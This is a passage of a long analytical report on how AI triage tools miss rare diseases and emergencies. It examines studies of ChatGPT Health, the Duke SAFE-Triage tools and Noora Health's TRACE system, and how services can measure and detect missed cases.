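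High blood pressure in pregnancy is common enough for clinicians to notice and fix a gap like this. They have added 48 rules since TRACE went into use. For a disease that appears once in several years, the gap could remain until a patient with the disease is misclassified.

A language model that works without fixed rules was probably trained on some text about most named diseases, but it can still fail to suggest the right one.

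### Symptoms shared with common illness

Rare diseases often begin with ordinary symptoms. Acute hepatic porphyria, an inherited metabolic disorder that affects about one person in 100,000, can cause attacks of severe abdominal pain with nausea and constipation. A urine test can detect it during an attack, but someone has to think to order it.

Pflock and colleagues looked for features that might raise suspicion. Patients with the diseases they studied tended to be under 65, with recurrent symptoms in several organ systems, unremarkable routine tests, a recognisable trigger and a family history of similar symptoms or a rare disease. Most of these features are too common to serve as red flags on their own, and the small studies behind them don't show how well a combination would work. A triage system would also have to ask about them, because a single message about today's stomach pain may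 not mention that it is the fifth attack this year.

People and software may both stop looking for other causes once a common explanation fits. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) analysed 216 cases in which a diagnostic system had left the right answer out of its top five. The system had settled on a diagnosis without enough evidence in 31 of the 108 rare-disease cases and 24 of the 108 common ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In *A quantitative and qualitative analysis of patient group narratives*, the misdiagnosis that patient groups reported most often was an isolated mental health problem (7.7% of the total), a label that can end the search for a physical cause.

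### Why a 0.05% chance can justify urgent care

A system can send a patient to the right place without naming the disease. The rule for weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm goes back to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) state it in terms of treatment, replacing the harm of a miss with *B*, the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and the harm of a false alarm with *H*, the net harm of treating someone who does not. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the threshold to other decisions, including referral to a higher level of care, which is close to a triage decision. When the probability of disease is 0.05%, referral is worthwhile if the benefit is about 2,000 times the harm.

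A fatal but treatable disease can exceed that ratio. Suppose the condition kills half of the patients who don't get urgent care, urgent care prevents 80% of those deaths, and each patient who dies loses 40 years of life. Urgent care then adds an average of 16 years, or about 140,000 hours, to the life of a patient who has the condition. If a needless visit to the emergency department takes six hours for each patient who doesn't have it, the ratio is about 23,000 and the threshold is about 0.004%. Staying at home would be the better choice only if a needless visit took more than about 70 hours.

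The same reasoning explains why clinicians may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very likely, an example in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. But they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment does so much harm.

An obvious objection to this argument is that the service would send about 10,000 people per million contacts to hospital to reach five, and those visits would delay care for others. Almost every symptom is also compatible with some rare and deadly disease, so a service that applied the argument to each symptom separately would send nearly everybody. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities precisely, either.

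Adding up the probabilities of the possible emergencies makes more sense. Suppose a patient's symptoms fit 20 rare emergencies at 0.05% each and one common emergency at 1.5%, for a total of 2.5%. If a service considers a miss as bad as 50 false alarms, its threshold for sending a patient to hospital is about 2%. This patient should therefore go, even though the most likely diagnosis is harmless and none of the rare emergencies would justify the visit alone. A system that picks a diagnosis first and then looks up its usual urgency will send this patient home.

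Urgency also depends on whether any treatment works better when started early. If none does, *B* is close to zero, and a routine appointment may be right even for a serious disease.

### How two tools performed

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, a study led from Duke University, tested urgency and diagnosis separately. It used a new evaluation framework, SAFE-Triage, to compare two tools meant for patients who have not yet reached hospital. In the prompted tool, GPT-5.2 asks questions, suggests a diagnosis, recommends a place of care and assigns a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). In the rule-augmented tool, a statistical model sets the ESI level and a language model writes the text.

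All the cases came from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records, and the researchers used them in three ways:

- **Vignettes.** Each tool interviewed a simulated patient in 40 written cases covering nine common complaints, and two critical care doctors rated the results. The researchers cut each history off where assessment in the emergency department began, so that the tools saw only what a patient could have reported.
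- **Emergency records.** Each tool assigned an ESI level to 10,030 records directly, without an interview.
- **Simulations.** Each tool handled 21 cases of five dangerous conditions, two of them rare, 20 times per case.

The doctors preferred the prompted tool on all 13 criteria, but they knew which tool they were rating. They rated the appropriateness of its triage advice 5.35 out of 6, compared with 4.25 for the rule-augmented tool. The table shows how often each tool assigned a less urgent level than the triage nurse had.

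| Emergency records | Number | Prompted tool | Rule-augmented tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,030 | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Nine complaints covered by the vignettes | 5,097 | 11.4% | 19.8% |
| All other complaints | 4,933 | 14.8% | 40.1% |
| Acute neurological complaints | 551 | 26.3% | 58.3% |
| ESI level 1, the most urgent | 1,185 | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| ESI level 1, too low by two levels or more | 1,185 | 1.9% | 45.1% |

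Both tools did worse than their averages on the groups that matter most. They under-triaged acute neurological complaints at about twice their overall rate and placed most level 1 patients too low. The size of the error also matters. The prompted tool nearly always put these patients at level 2, which is still high-risk, while the rule-augmented tool put almost half of them at level 3 or below.

Not every disagreement is an error by the tool. Unlike the tools, the nurses could see the patients and had their vital signs, and a need for immediate lifesaving treatment may be obvious only in person. The nurses' levels are also an imperfect standard. In a linked analysis of 10,000 admissions, 281 patients died, and the nurses had assigned 44 of them to level 3, though a death after admission doesn't prove that the original level was wrong. Every patient in the study was admitted to hospital, and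 only 43 of the 10,030 were at level 4 or 5, so the results can't show whether either tool would recognise someone who could safely stay at home.

### Right urgency, wrong name

The rare conditions were thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura (TTP) and exacerbations of myasthenia gravis. In TTP, small clots form throughout the body, using up platelets and reducing blood flow to organs. Pflock and colleagues put the usual, acquired form at 1.5 to 6 new cases per million people a year in Europe. Emergency treatment includes exchanging the patient's plasma. Myasthenia gravis weakens the muscles, and in a crisis the patient may become unable to breathe.

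In the table below, a match means the level a tool assigned most often over the 20 runs was the same as the nurse's. A condition counts as named if it was the primary diagnosis in the output.

| Condition | Cases | Urgency matched, prompted | Urgency matched, rule-augmented | Named, prompted | Named, rule-augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Myasthenia gravis exacerbation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 45 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
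| Stroke | 4 | 3 | 4 | 63 of 80 | 47 of 80 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 44 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| Heart attack | 4 | 2 | 3 | 58 of 80 | 40 of 80 |

For myasthenia gravis, the rule-augmented tool always matched the urgency but never named the disease, although 20 of its 80 outputs mentioned a general nerve or muscle problem. For TTP, even the better tool almost never gave the right name. This is understandable because the diagnosis depends on blood tests that are unavailable at triage. In the two TTP cases where the urgency did not match, the prompted tool was one level too low both times, while the rule-augmented tool was one level too low once and one level too high once.

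Naming the disease correctly didn't guarantee enough urgency either. Across the 12 cases of stroke, pulmonary embolism and heart attack, the prompted tool named the disease correctly more often than the rule-augmented tool, but it under-triaged three cases while the rule-augmented tool under-triaged one.

Nine rare cases prove very little. Four matches out of four are compatible with a true match rate as low as 40%, and three out of five with anything from about 15% to 95%. Running each case 20 times shows how much a tool's answers vary but adds no new patients. For example, a tool that always recognised two of the four patients with myasthenia gravis and never the other two would score 40 of 80, close to the prompted tool's 45. Myasthenia gravis may also have been the easier test, because exacerbations usually happen to people who already have the diagnosis, and the simulated patients could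 draw on their medical history.

Matching the urgency may also be less impressive than it looks. Nurses had put nearly half of the 10,030 patients at level 2, so a tool that gave everyone level 2 would have matched them nearly half the time. The simulations show that a tool can recognize the condition but assign the wrong urgency, or miss the condition but assign the right urgency, but they can't provide a reliable rate for either.

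### Why rules hurt in one study and helped in another

Structured rules helped a language model catch many more emergencies at Noora Health. The tool with "rules" in the Duke study missed more, but the word means something different there.

Noora Health's rules came from clinicians, so a seizure counts as an emergency however few seizures the data contains. The Duke tool had no such red-flag rules. It first used a regression to estimate the ESI level from age, sex, high blood pressure, diabetes and nine common complaints. It then used a decision tree, fitted to the regression's errors, to adjust the estimate according to whether particular symptoms were present, and rounded the result to the nearest level. The tree also supplied most of the yes-or-no questions patients answered.

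Several features of this design could have caused under-triage. Averaging pulls extreme cases towards the middle. If the model gives a patient a 40% chance of being level 1, a 40% chance of level 2 and a 20% chance of level 3, the average is 1.8, which rounds to level 2. A patient reaches level 1 only if the average falls below 1.5. A decision tree fitted to overall error is also unlikely to include a rare symptom, even a decisive one, because classifying those few patients correctly barely reduces the total error.

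The tool also treated any symptom missing from the record as absent. When it interviewed a patient, the answers had no effect on the ESI level, because it calculated the level from the case record. One of the 40 vignettes resembles the case of the woman with cauda equina syndrome. A man in his sixties had worsening back pain, and his record mentioned leg weakness and loss of bowel control. The rule-augmented tool asked about numbness, leg weakness or bowel function in all 20 runs, but never recorded a positive answer. It diagnosed low back pain and assigned level 3, although the nurse had assigned level 1. The prompted tool identified both symptoms every time and listed a serious spinal cause, but still assigned only level 2.

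Another vignette described a young woman with fever, headache and a stiff neck, which can be signs of meningitis. The rule-augmented tool generated a question about her neck in only two of 20 runs and assigned level 3. The prompted tool included meningitis in its output in every run and assigned level 2, again one level below the nurse's rating.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that coarse categories alone can increase under-triage. The researchers replaced the free-text complaint in each record with a standard general-practice code and changed nothing else. The prompted tool's exact accuracy rose slightly, from 57.5% to 60.1%, but its under-triage more than doubled, from 13.1% to 27.6%. Monitoring only accuracy would have shown an improvement. The change made little difference to the rule-augmented tool, perhaps because it already used coarse categories.

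These explanations are plausible but unproven. The two Duke tools differed in several ways, including the language model that wrote most of the text, and the rule-augmented tool's results on the 10,030 records probably overstate its performance because the researchers fitted its model to those records. Noora Health's test favoured rules because its labels came from the same protocol as the rules. A fair comparison would run both kinds of rule on the same patients with the same language model. Until somebody does that, the safest reading is that rules help when they state what clinicians know about dangerous combinations, and can hurt when they force a patient's account into a few common categories.

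### What a monitor should score

For a patient who turns out to have a rare or must-not-miss condition, a service should score urgency, recognition and care separately.

The urgency score measures how much more or less urgent the disposition was than the patient's symptoms required at the time. This is the most important score for safety at the first contact. If a patient with TTP reaches an emergency department quickly and has a blood test, it matters little that the triage system never named the disease.

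Recognising the condition still matters when the urgency is right, because a wrong name can mislead the clinician who takes over. Both Duke tools write a summary for that clinician, and a summary headed "low back pain" could discourage a closer look. The score should also give credit for partial answers. The rule-augmented tool reported "cardiopulmonary disease" in 24 of its 80 outputs for pulmonary embolism, and the study did not count this as naming the condition. The term is vague, but it points towards the heart and lungs and is much safer than a label such as anxiety.

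The third score records whether the patient reached a place that could diagnose and treat the condition. Someone with a myasthenic crisis needs close monitoring of their breathing, so a correct "urgent" label helps little if the patient stays at home or goes to a walk-in clinic that can't provide that monitoring.

For slower rare diseases, a service has to follow the patient over several contacts. Pflock and colleagues report an average wait of 4.7 years for a correct diagnosis. A routine appointment may have been the right disposition each time the patient sought help during those years, in which case scores for single contacts would show no error.

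## How often do AI systems miss emergencies in tests?

Published miss rates vary widely, even for a single product. In January 2026, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested it. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies in their main test and none in a supplementary one. Much of that difference comes from the choice of cases. A later test of other models changed only the wording and the answer format, and the miss rate still ranged from 17% to 50%.

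### The Mount Sinai test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios covering 21 areas of medicine for the main test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. The researchers then varied four details in each of these 60 versions: the patient's race, their gender, whether they faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether a relative or friend had played down the symptoms. Two options for each detail gave 16 variants of each version, for 960 responses in total.

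Each prompt required a short explanation, a confidence score and a triage level from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now). Three doctors had independently set the correct levels using published guidelines. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Half of the vignettes had a single correct level, and the other half were edge cases where the doctors considered two neighbouring levels reasonable.

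ChatGPT Health did best on moderately urgent cases. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%), it underestimated the urgency and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It correctly identified only 35% of non-urgent cases, according to Pulse, a news site for British GPs.

### Two diseases behind the headline rate

The 64 responses came from just four vignettes: two versions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, so the tool missed 88% of the asthma emergencies and 16% of the DKA ones.

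If the 64 responses had come from 64 unrelated patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 63%. But they cover only two diseases, so the real uncertainty is much larger. One of the journal's reviewers made a similar point about the whole study, writing that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if most variations leave its output unchanged.

The reviewers also questioned the small number of emergencies, and Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by testing four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling these with the original results would reduce the miss rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither the original rate nor the pooled one estimates how often real users with an emergency get bad advice, because the researchers didn't choose the cases to match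 the emergencies users ask about.

They suggest that the tool recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. Its explanations are consistent with this. In the asthma case, it described slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but added that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and that the patient was still speaking in full sentences. In the other case, it named "early or mild DKA" but recommended outpatient care. A monitor that only checked whether the answers mentioned the right danger signs would have passed both.

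Test results did not clearly help with emergencies. Including them raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly by preventing over-triage of mild cases. Among emergencies, under-triage was 47% without test results and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The published counts imply that all five DKA misses came from the version that included blood results.

The confidence scores did not help identify errors. They averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the association between confidence and accuracy disappeared when the researchers compared responses to the same vignette. A service that reviewed only low-confidence answers would have found few of the misses.

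### When a relative plays down the symptoms

In edge cases, the tool departed from its usual answer in 13.3% of responses when family or friends made a reassuring remark, compared with 3.3% without one. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the published figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares variants of the same vignette.

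Irrelevant remarks shifted the tool's advice towards less urgent care in 21 cases and towards more urgent care in 19, although NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* (2026) reported a significant shift towards less urgent care. Only three of the 480 edge-case responses fell below the lowest level the doctors considered safe. This is better evidence that such remarks make the tool's answers unstable than that they make them dangerous.

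The reassuring remark can affect other models much more strongly. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two of them all 16 variants of the DKA vignette that had no test results. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight variants without the remark, but in only one of the eight with it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time.

Race and gender had no statistically significant effect in the Mount Sinai test, but the test was too small to rule out an effect. The odds ratio for race was 1.96, which would mean more under-triage of Black patients, but the confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 7.53.

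### Crisis messages that came and went

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner, with a link to the US crisis line, below its answer to someone with suicidal thoughts. In one scenario from the main test, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette had no test results, but in none of 16 when it included normal results. The triage outcomes were the same in both versions.

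The researchers then tested a larger set of seven scenarios in two versions each, which gave 14 vignettes and 224 responses. The banner appeared for only four vignettes, and never in the 160 responses to the other ten. In three scenarios the patient had thought about a suicide method, and only one of those six vignettes triggered the banner. In another scenario, the patient had daily suicidal thoughts but no method in mind, and the banner appeared in 23 of 32 responses.

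Mount Sinai's press release described the crisis alerts as inverted relative to risk and referred to specific plans for self-harm. The revised manuscript describes fleeting thoughts about a method, and the researchers told the reviewers they had found no systematic relationship between the alerts and severity. Seven scenarios are too few to establish an inversion, but an alert that disappears when someone adds a normal blood test is still alarming. A service should count crisis alerts separately from dispositions, since an alert can fail while the disposition stays the same.

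### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Pulse that it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. It also said it continuously updates and refines the model.

The first objection is reasonable. Patients don't usually ask for a single-letter answer, and the prompt told the model to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the miss rate they measured is probably a lower bound, because real users give messier and less complete information. That may be true of a first message, but real users can also answer a follow-up question.

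Updates limit how long any result remains valid. The researchers acknowledge that their supplementary tests on 27 January may have reached a different version from the one they tested on 9 to 11 January. OpenAI has since announced Health in ChatGPT, a space for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026). Because an update can add or remove misses, frequent updates are a reason to repeat the test.

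### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues, most of them at Macquarie University in Sydney, examined how much the result depends on the test itself. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the companies' programming interfaces. Their results therefore can't show how often ChatGPT Health itself misses emergencies.

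They took the 60 Mount Sinai vignettes in their reference version, without the 16 variations, and ran them in four formats:

- **Original format.** The Mount Sinai prompt, word for word, with a letter as the answer.
- **Original wording, free text.** The same prompt without the instructions on how to answer.
- **Patient's wording, free text.** A rewrite that sounds like a patient's message but keeps every fact.
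- **Patient's wording, forced letter.** The same rewrite, followed by an instruction to reply with one letter and nothing else.

A language model produced the rewrites, and a doctor checked them against the originals. The researchers replaced eight of the 60 because the new wording changed the urgency or the content. Two language models then converted each free-text answer into a letter.

The table shows how many responses to the four emergency vignettes were below D. Where the judges disagreed, it gives both counts.

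| Emergency vignette | Original format | Original wording, free text | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKA with test results | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 12 | 5 or 1 of 6 | 9 or 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma with test results | 0 of 12 | 1 or 0 of 6 | 5 or 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 8 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
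| Under-triage rate | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

The format affected results on the four emergencies far more than overall accuracy, which stayed between 78.7% and 84.4% across all 60 vignettes.

In the original format, the miss rate was 17% for these six models and 52% for ChatGPT Health, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 52% pools all 16 variants. On the four reference vignettes alone, ChatGPT Health missed one of four. Even that comparison is weak because it depends on a single unusual answer. ChatGPT Health sent the asthma patient without test results to the emergency department in the reference version, but in none of the other 15 variants. Without that answer, it would have missed two of four.

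Models sometimes do better in free text. In an earlier experiment with 17 scenarios that language models had helped to write, the same researchers asked five models about an asthma attack 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times when it had to answer with a letter and 25 times in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 0 times with a letter and 25 times in free text, while two Claude models chose it all 25 times in both formats. In the first version of the paper, the researchers concluded from such results that natural interaction corrects triage failures. They withdrew that as a general claim in the latest version because the Mount Sinai vignettes gave the opposite result.

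### Why same-day advice counted as a miss

When the six models answered in free text, half of the judges' labels for the four emergencies were below D. All of these were Cs given to same-day advice, which has no level of its own on the scale. The usual answer to the symptoms-only DKA vignette was that this looked like DKA and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check.

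The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice. They therefore scored "be seen today" as C, even though the same answer included advice to go straight to hospital if the readings were high.

When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, all 12 responses were D. Each format produced a new response, so the models may have recommended less urgent care when they wrote in prose. A patient who reads "be seen today" may well finish work before seeking care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the responses were new, but elsewhere they say that the advice stayed the same and only the score changed.

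By a rough keyword count, the advice to go to hospital depended on information the model did not have in 60% of all free-text answers, and 37% of answers included at least one question for the patient. The test stopped after the first answer, but a real patient could have replied.

The answer key is also open to dispute. A doctor who reviewed 24 sample answers without seeing the judges' scores considered the C-level advice in two of these emergency vignettes appropriate and safe. In a second review, of 15 contested answers, the doctor's own choice of urgency fell outside the answer key nine times. The asthma patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and this doctor did not think immediate emergency care was the only defensible advice. One doctor does not outweigh three who worked from published guidelines, but 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses depend on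 the emergency label for the asthma case.

### When the evidence arrives in sequence

Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers. A September 2026 study, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, uses part of this design. A nurse asks the questions, and the model assigns an ESI level after the first four turns, which cover the chief complaint, and again after each quarter of the remaining conversation.

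The researchers tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 425 conversations that language models had generated from real emergency records. They measured agreement with the correct level using a weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete written record. When given the conversations, they scored between 0.32 and 0.47 after the first four turns and between 0.33 and 0.46 at the end, so the additional evidence did not help on average.

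The researchers deleted different turns to find out which part of the conversation determined the answer. Removing the opening four turns changed the first score by up to 0.21, while removing later ones made almost no difference.

In the turns after the chief complaint, Claude and GPT both identified the same red flags, an average of 3.8 per conversation for the most urgent patients and 1.8 for the least urgent. But in the four models whose internal probabilities were available, the probability of the correct triage level fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of two to six. Every model under-triaged the most urgent patients at every stage and placed most patients at level 2 or 3. SAFE-Triage, the evaluation led from Duke University, also found under-triage at level 1.

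Three emergency clinicians read 50 of the generated conversations and could wait as long as they liked before choosing a level. They scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.295 under the same conditions. The clinicians tended to wait for more of the conversation than the models did. They also co-authored the paper, but that can hardly explain such a wide gap in scores.

The generated conversations may make the models look worse than they are. On another 50 conversations, written by clinicians, the models' final scores were between 0.48 and 0.63, although the intervals are wide (0.37 to 0.83 for the best model). More evidence didn't significantly improve the scores there either. The scores also combine under-triage with over-triage, so they can't be converted into a miss rate.

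Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor taking a majority vote over five answers solved the problem. The models also agreed with each other more than with the correct triage levels, so a second model used as a check would often repeat the first one's mistake.

These results make it less likely that a patient's reply would lead to the right advice after a conditional answer in the Macquarie test. A model that has classified the case as mild DKA may not recommend more urgent care when the patient reports a high reading. But a patient already told to go to hospital if the reading is high can go without asking again. Neither study tested these possibilities.

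### How often nurses and older software get it wrong

Nurses make many triage errors too. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to the emergency departments of 21 US hospitals between 2016 and 2020. It estimated that about a third of the visits had the wrong triage level. Triage missed about one in three critically ill patients (sensitivity was 66%).

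These nurses appear to have done much worse than the three clinicians who read the conversations, but they were triaging real patients in working emergency departments, while the clinicians had a complete written conversation and no queue. Human results depend on the test as much as AI results do. The nurses' 66% and ChatGPT Health's 48% don't show that nurses are safer, because the first figure covers millions of visits and the second covers two diseases. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to test nurses and the AI on the same patients and score both against the same standard.

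Results also varied widely for the symptom checkers that came before chatbots. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies of these earlier tools. A 2015 study of 23 tools found that they triaged 80% of emergencies correctly, while a 2020 study of conditions relevant to Australia found 63%. In a third study, a single tool triaged 39% of eye emergencies correctly, compared with 88% of non-urgent eye cases. These results are weak evidence about current models. The studies also used different cases and mostly different tools, so we can't tell from the drop from 80% to 63% whether symptom checkers got worse.

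### What a service has to keep constant

A service that tracks its own miss rate can run into the same problem. If it reruns a fixed set of test cases, called a replay set, after every update, the rate may change even if the system's advice doesn't.

The Macquarie data include 24 free-text responses to the four emergencies in their original wording. Two judges scored these same responses, and one rated 11 as too low (46%) while the other rated six as too low (25%). A service that switched from the first judge to the second would appear to have nearly halved its misses, even though nothing had changed for patients.

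The software that reads the scores can also cause errors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that an early version of theirs misread answers containing formatting symbols and counted over-triage that had not happened.

The instructions given to the model also matter. In a single trial run, the researchers added a long instruction to think like a frontline clinician, separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient, and choose one of four dispositions. Accuracy on the patient-style messages was 90% for GPT-5.3 Instant, compared with 74% in ordinary free text, but 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 81%. Results from a test that leaves out the instructions a service uses in practice may therefore not apply to that service.

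A miss rate means little unless the service states the triage scale, the answer format and the person or model that scored the answers, and keeps all three the same across tests. The service should also state how the scorer handles conditional advice and how many different cases the responses cover. For example, "33 of 64 responses to four vignettes about two diseases" is much harder to misread than "52% of emergencies".

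Sometimes a service has to make a change, for example when a company withdraws the model that the service uses as a judge. Before switching, the service can score the same stored answers with both the old and new judges and report the difference. It needs the full text of those answers, because a stored letter alone doesn't show whether a C meant "today" or "the day after tomorrow". If the answer format changes, the service needs new responses to the same cases in both formats.

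The test format should also match what patients see. If they receive advice in prose, the service should score that prose, preferably on a scale with a separate level for same-day care, rather than force the model to choose a letter that patients won't see.

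## How can a service find out that its system missed someone?

When a triage system flags a patient as an emergency, a clinician usually examines the patient and soon learns whether the flag was right. When the system doesn't flag a patient, nobody has a particular reason to check. The patient may recover, go to a different hospital, or die at home without anyone connecting the death to the triage advice.

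This difference distorts the sensitivity that a service measures, a problem statisticians call verification bias. The hypothetical service with 100,000 contacts flagged 900 of its 1,000 emergencies and missed 100. If it learns of only 10 of those misses, it knows of 910 emergencies and calculates a sensitivity of 98.9% instead of the true 90%.

The bias also makes services that look harder for missed cases appear to perform worse. If the service improves its follow-up and finds 50 of the 100 misses, its measured sensitivity falls to 94.7%, although the system has not changed. A comparison between two services would favour the one that knew less about its unflagged patients.

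Even with good follow-up, a service can overlook missed cases if it chooses the wrong statistic. *Activation of Emergency Department Stroke Protocol by Emergency Medical Services* compared Israeli ambulance crews' suspicions in 2019 with emergency department doctors' diagnoses. The crews suspected a stroke in 743 of 23,061 patients, and doctors diagnosed a stroke in 88 patients whom the crews had not suspected. The paper gives a negative predictive value of 100% (99.6% before rounding), meaning that practically all of the unsuspected patients had no stroke, and concludes that crews almost never miss one. But it reports that only 20% of the suspicions were correct. If that applies to all 743 patients, the crews recognised about 149 strokes and missed 88, or 37% of the total.

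The researchers could count those 88 strokes because the patients who weren't suspected of having a stroke also went to the emergency department. Most patients whom an online triage system doesn't flag never go there, so a service has to find out what happened to them in other ways.

| Source of evidence | What it can catch | Typical delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician overrides | Cases where a nurse or doctor disagrees with the system | Minutes to days | Cases no clinician reads, and errors the clinician shares |
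| Patient complaints | Misses that caused obvious harm | Weeks to years | Patients who recovered, died, or never blamed the advice |
| Follow-up calls | Worsening symptoms, visits elsewhere, symptoms the system never asked about | Days to weeks | People who don't answer, and diseases nobody has diagnosed yet |
| Linkage to emergency visits, admissions and deaths | Serious outcomes, whether or not anyone suspected an error | Weeks to months | Patients the service cannot identify, and misses that did no lasting harm |
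| Expert review of a random sample of unflagged cases | Red flags that the patient stated and the system ignored or ranked too low | Days to weeks | Symptoms that never entered the record |

### What nurses' corrections show at Noora Health

Overrides are the fastest source of evidence about missed cases, and Noora Health has published figures for them. Its nurses can mark a flag from its triage system, TRACE, as a false alarm or report an emergency that TRACE missed. Jagga and colleagues report that TRACE has handled 152,421 queries since June 2026 and flagged 28,535 of them (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as wrong and did not report more missed emergencies than before.

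About 82% of the flags were correct, judging by the nurses' marks. On the test set, where clinicians had labelled each query, only 62% were correct. If the rate was also 62% in practice, about 10,800 of the flags were false alarms, and the nurses marked fewer than half of those as wrong.

Part of the gap could be real. In the test, TRACE wrongly flagged 26% of the queries that were not emergencies. A live service with that false-alarm rate would flag at least 26% of its messages, even if none were emergencies, but TRACE flagged only 18.7%. The live messages must therefore have been easier on average, or the system must have changed. Both are plausible, since many live messages are routine questions and clinicians have kept adding rules. However, the flag rate is not enough to determine which precision is right. If TRACE still catches 81% of emergencies, a false-alarm rate of about 4% would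 fit the nurses' marks, and about 8% would fit the test set's precision.

The nurses' marks may also be too generous. A flag counts as correct unless somebody objects, so a busy nurse who deals with the patient without objecting has in effect confirmed it. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses label messages under time pressure and sometimes make mistakes or depart from the protocol. Nurses also see TRACE's label before they decide, and people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation (automation bias). Some of the difference could also come from honest disagreement, because a nurse may consider a referral sensible when the protocol doesn't require one.

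Nurses' reports of missed emergencies are much weaker evidence than their marks on flagged messages. A nurse who opens a flagged message can accept or reject the flag, but to report a miss she has to recognise an emergency among 123,886 unflagged messages without a prompt, and then take the time to record it.

The test results give another reason for doubt. The old system missed 43% of the emergencies in the test and TRACE missed 19%. If that improvement carried over to live messages, missed emergencies should have dropped by more than half. Jagga and colleagues say only that reports did not increase, and give no count. If reports stayed level while misses halved, they don't track misses. A sharp fall in reports would have been encouraging and worth publishing.

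A sensitivity of 81% would mean that TRACE failed to flag between 4,000 and 5,500 emergencies, depending on which precision is correct. This estimate is an illustration, since the false-alarm rate clearly differed from the one in the test and the sensitivity may have too. The estimate also overstates the harm, because a nurse answers every message and may recognise an emergency without the flag. A chatbot that advises patients directly produces no nurse overrides.

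Noora Health is setting up a process to check the clinical accuracy of the overrides, and it plans a randomised trial of the whole WhatsApp service that will measure patients' outcomes. In the meantime, a service in this position could ask a second clinician to label a random sample of flagged and unflagged messages without seeing the system's label or the nurse's mark.

### Waiting for complaints, or calling patients

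Complaints cost nothing to collect and sometimes reveal failures that no one had imagined, but they are a poor measure of how often a system fails. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, a review from 2025, notes that early studies of diagnostic error relied on known cases, such as closed malpractice claims, which tended to be more harmful. Complaints about triage are likely to overrepresent harmful cases too. Before complaining, the patient, or a relative if the patient has died, has to learn the true diagnosis, remember what the triage system advised, and believe that different advice would have helped.

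Calling patients removes most of those conditions. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues, 2026) used data on 1,204 patients from four Swiss emergency departments. For 14 days after the visit, study nurses searched hospital records and telephoned patients or their general practitioners, giving up only after three attempts on separate days. Two doctors then compared the diagnosis from the visit with the later one and found a real discrepancy in 101 patients (8.4%).

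Even this careful follow-up found no hospital stay or other medical care after the visit for 303 patients, a quarter of the total. The researchers assumed that these patients' diagnoses had not changed. That is probably right for most people who felt well enough to stay away from doctors, but nobody had checked whether it was true of these patients. Five patients died within the 14 days. Only one had a changed diagnosis on record, and the change was unrelated to the cause of death.

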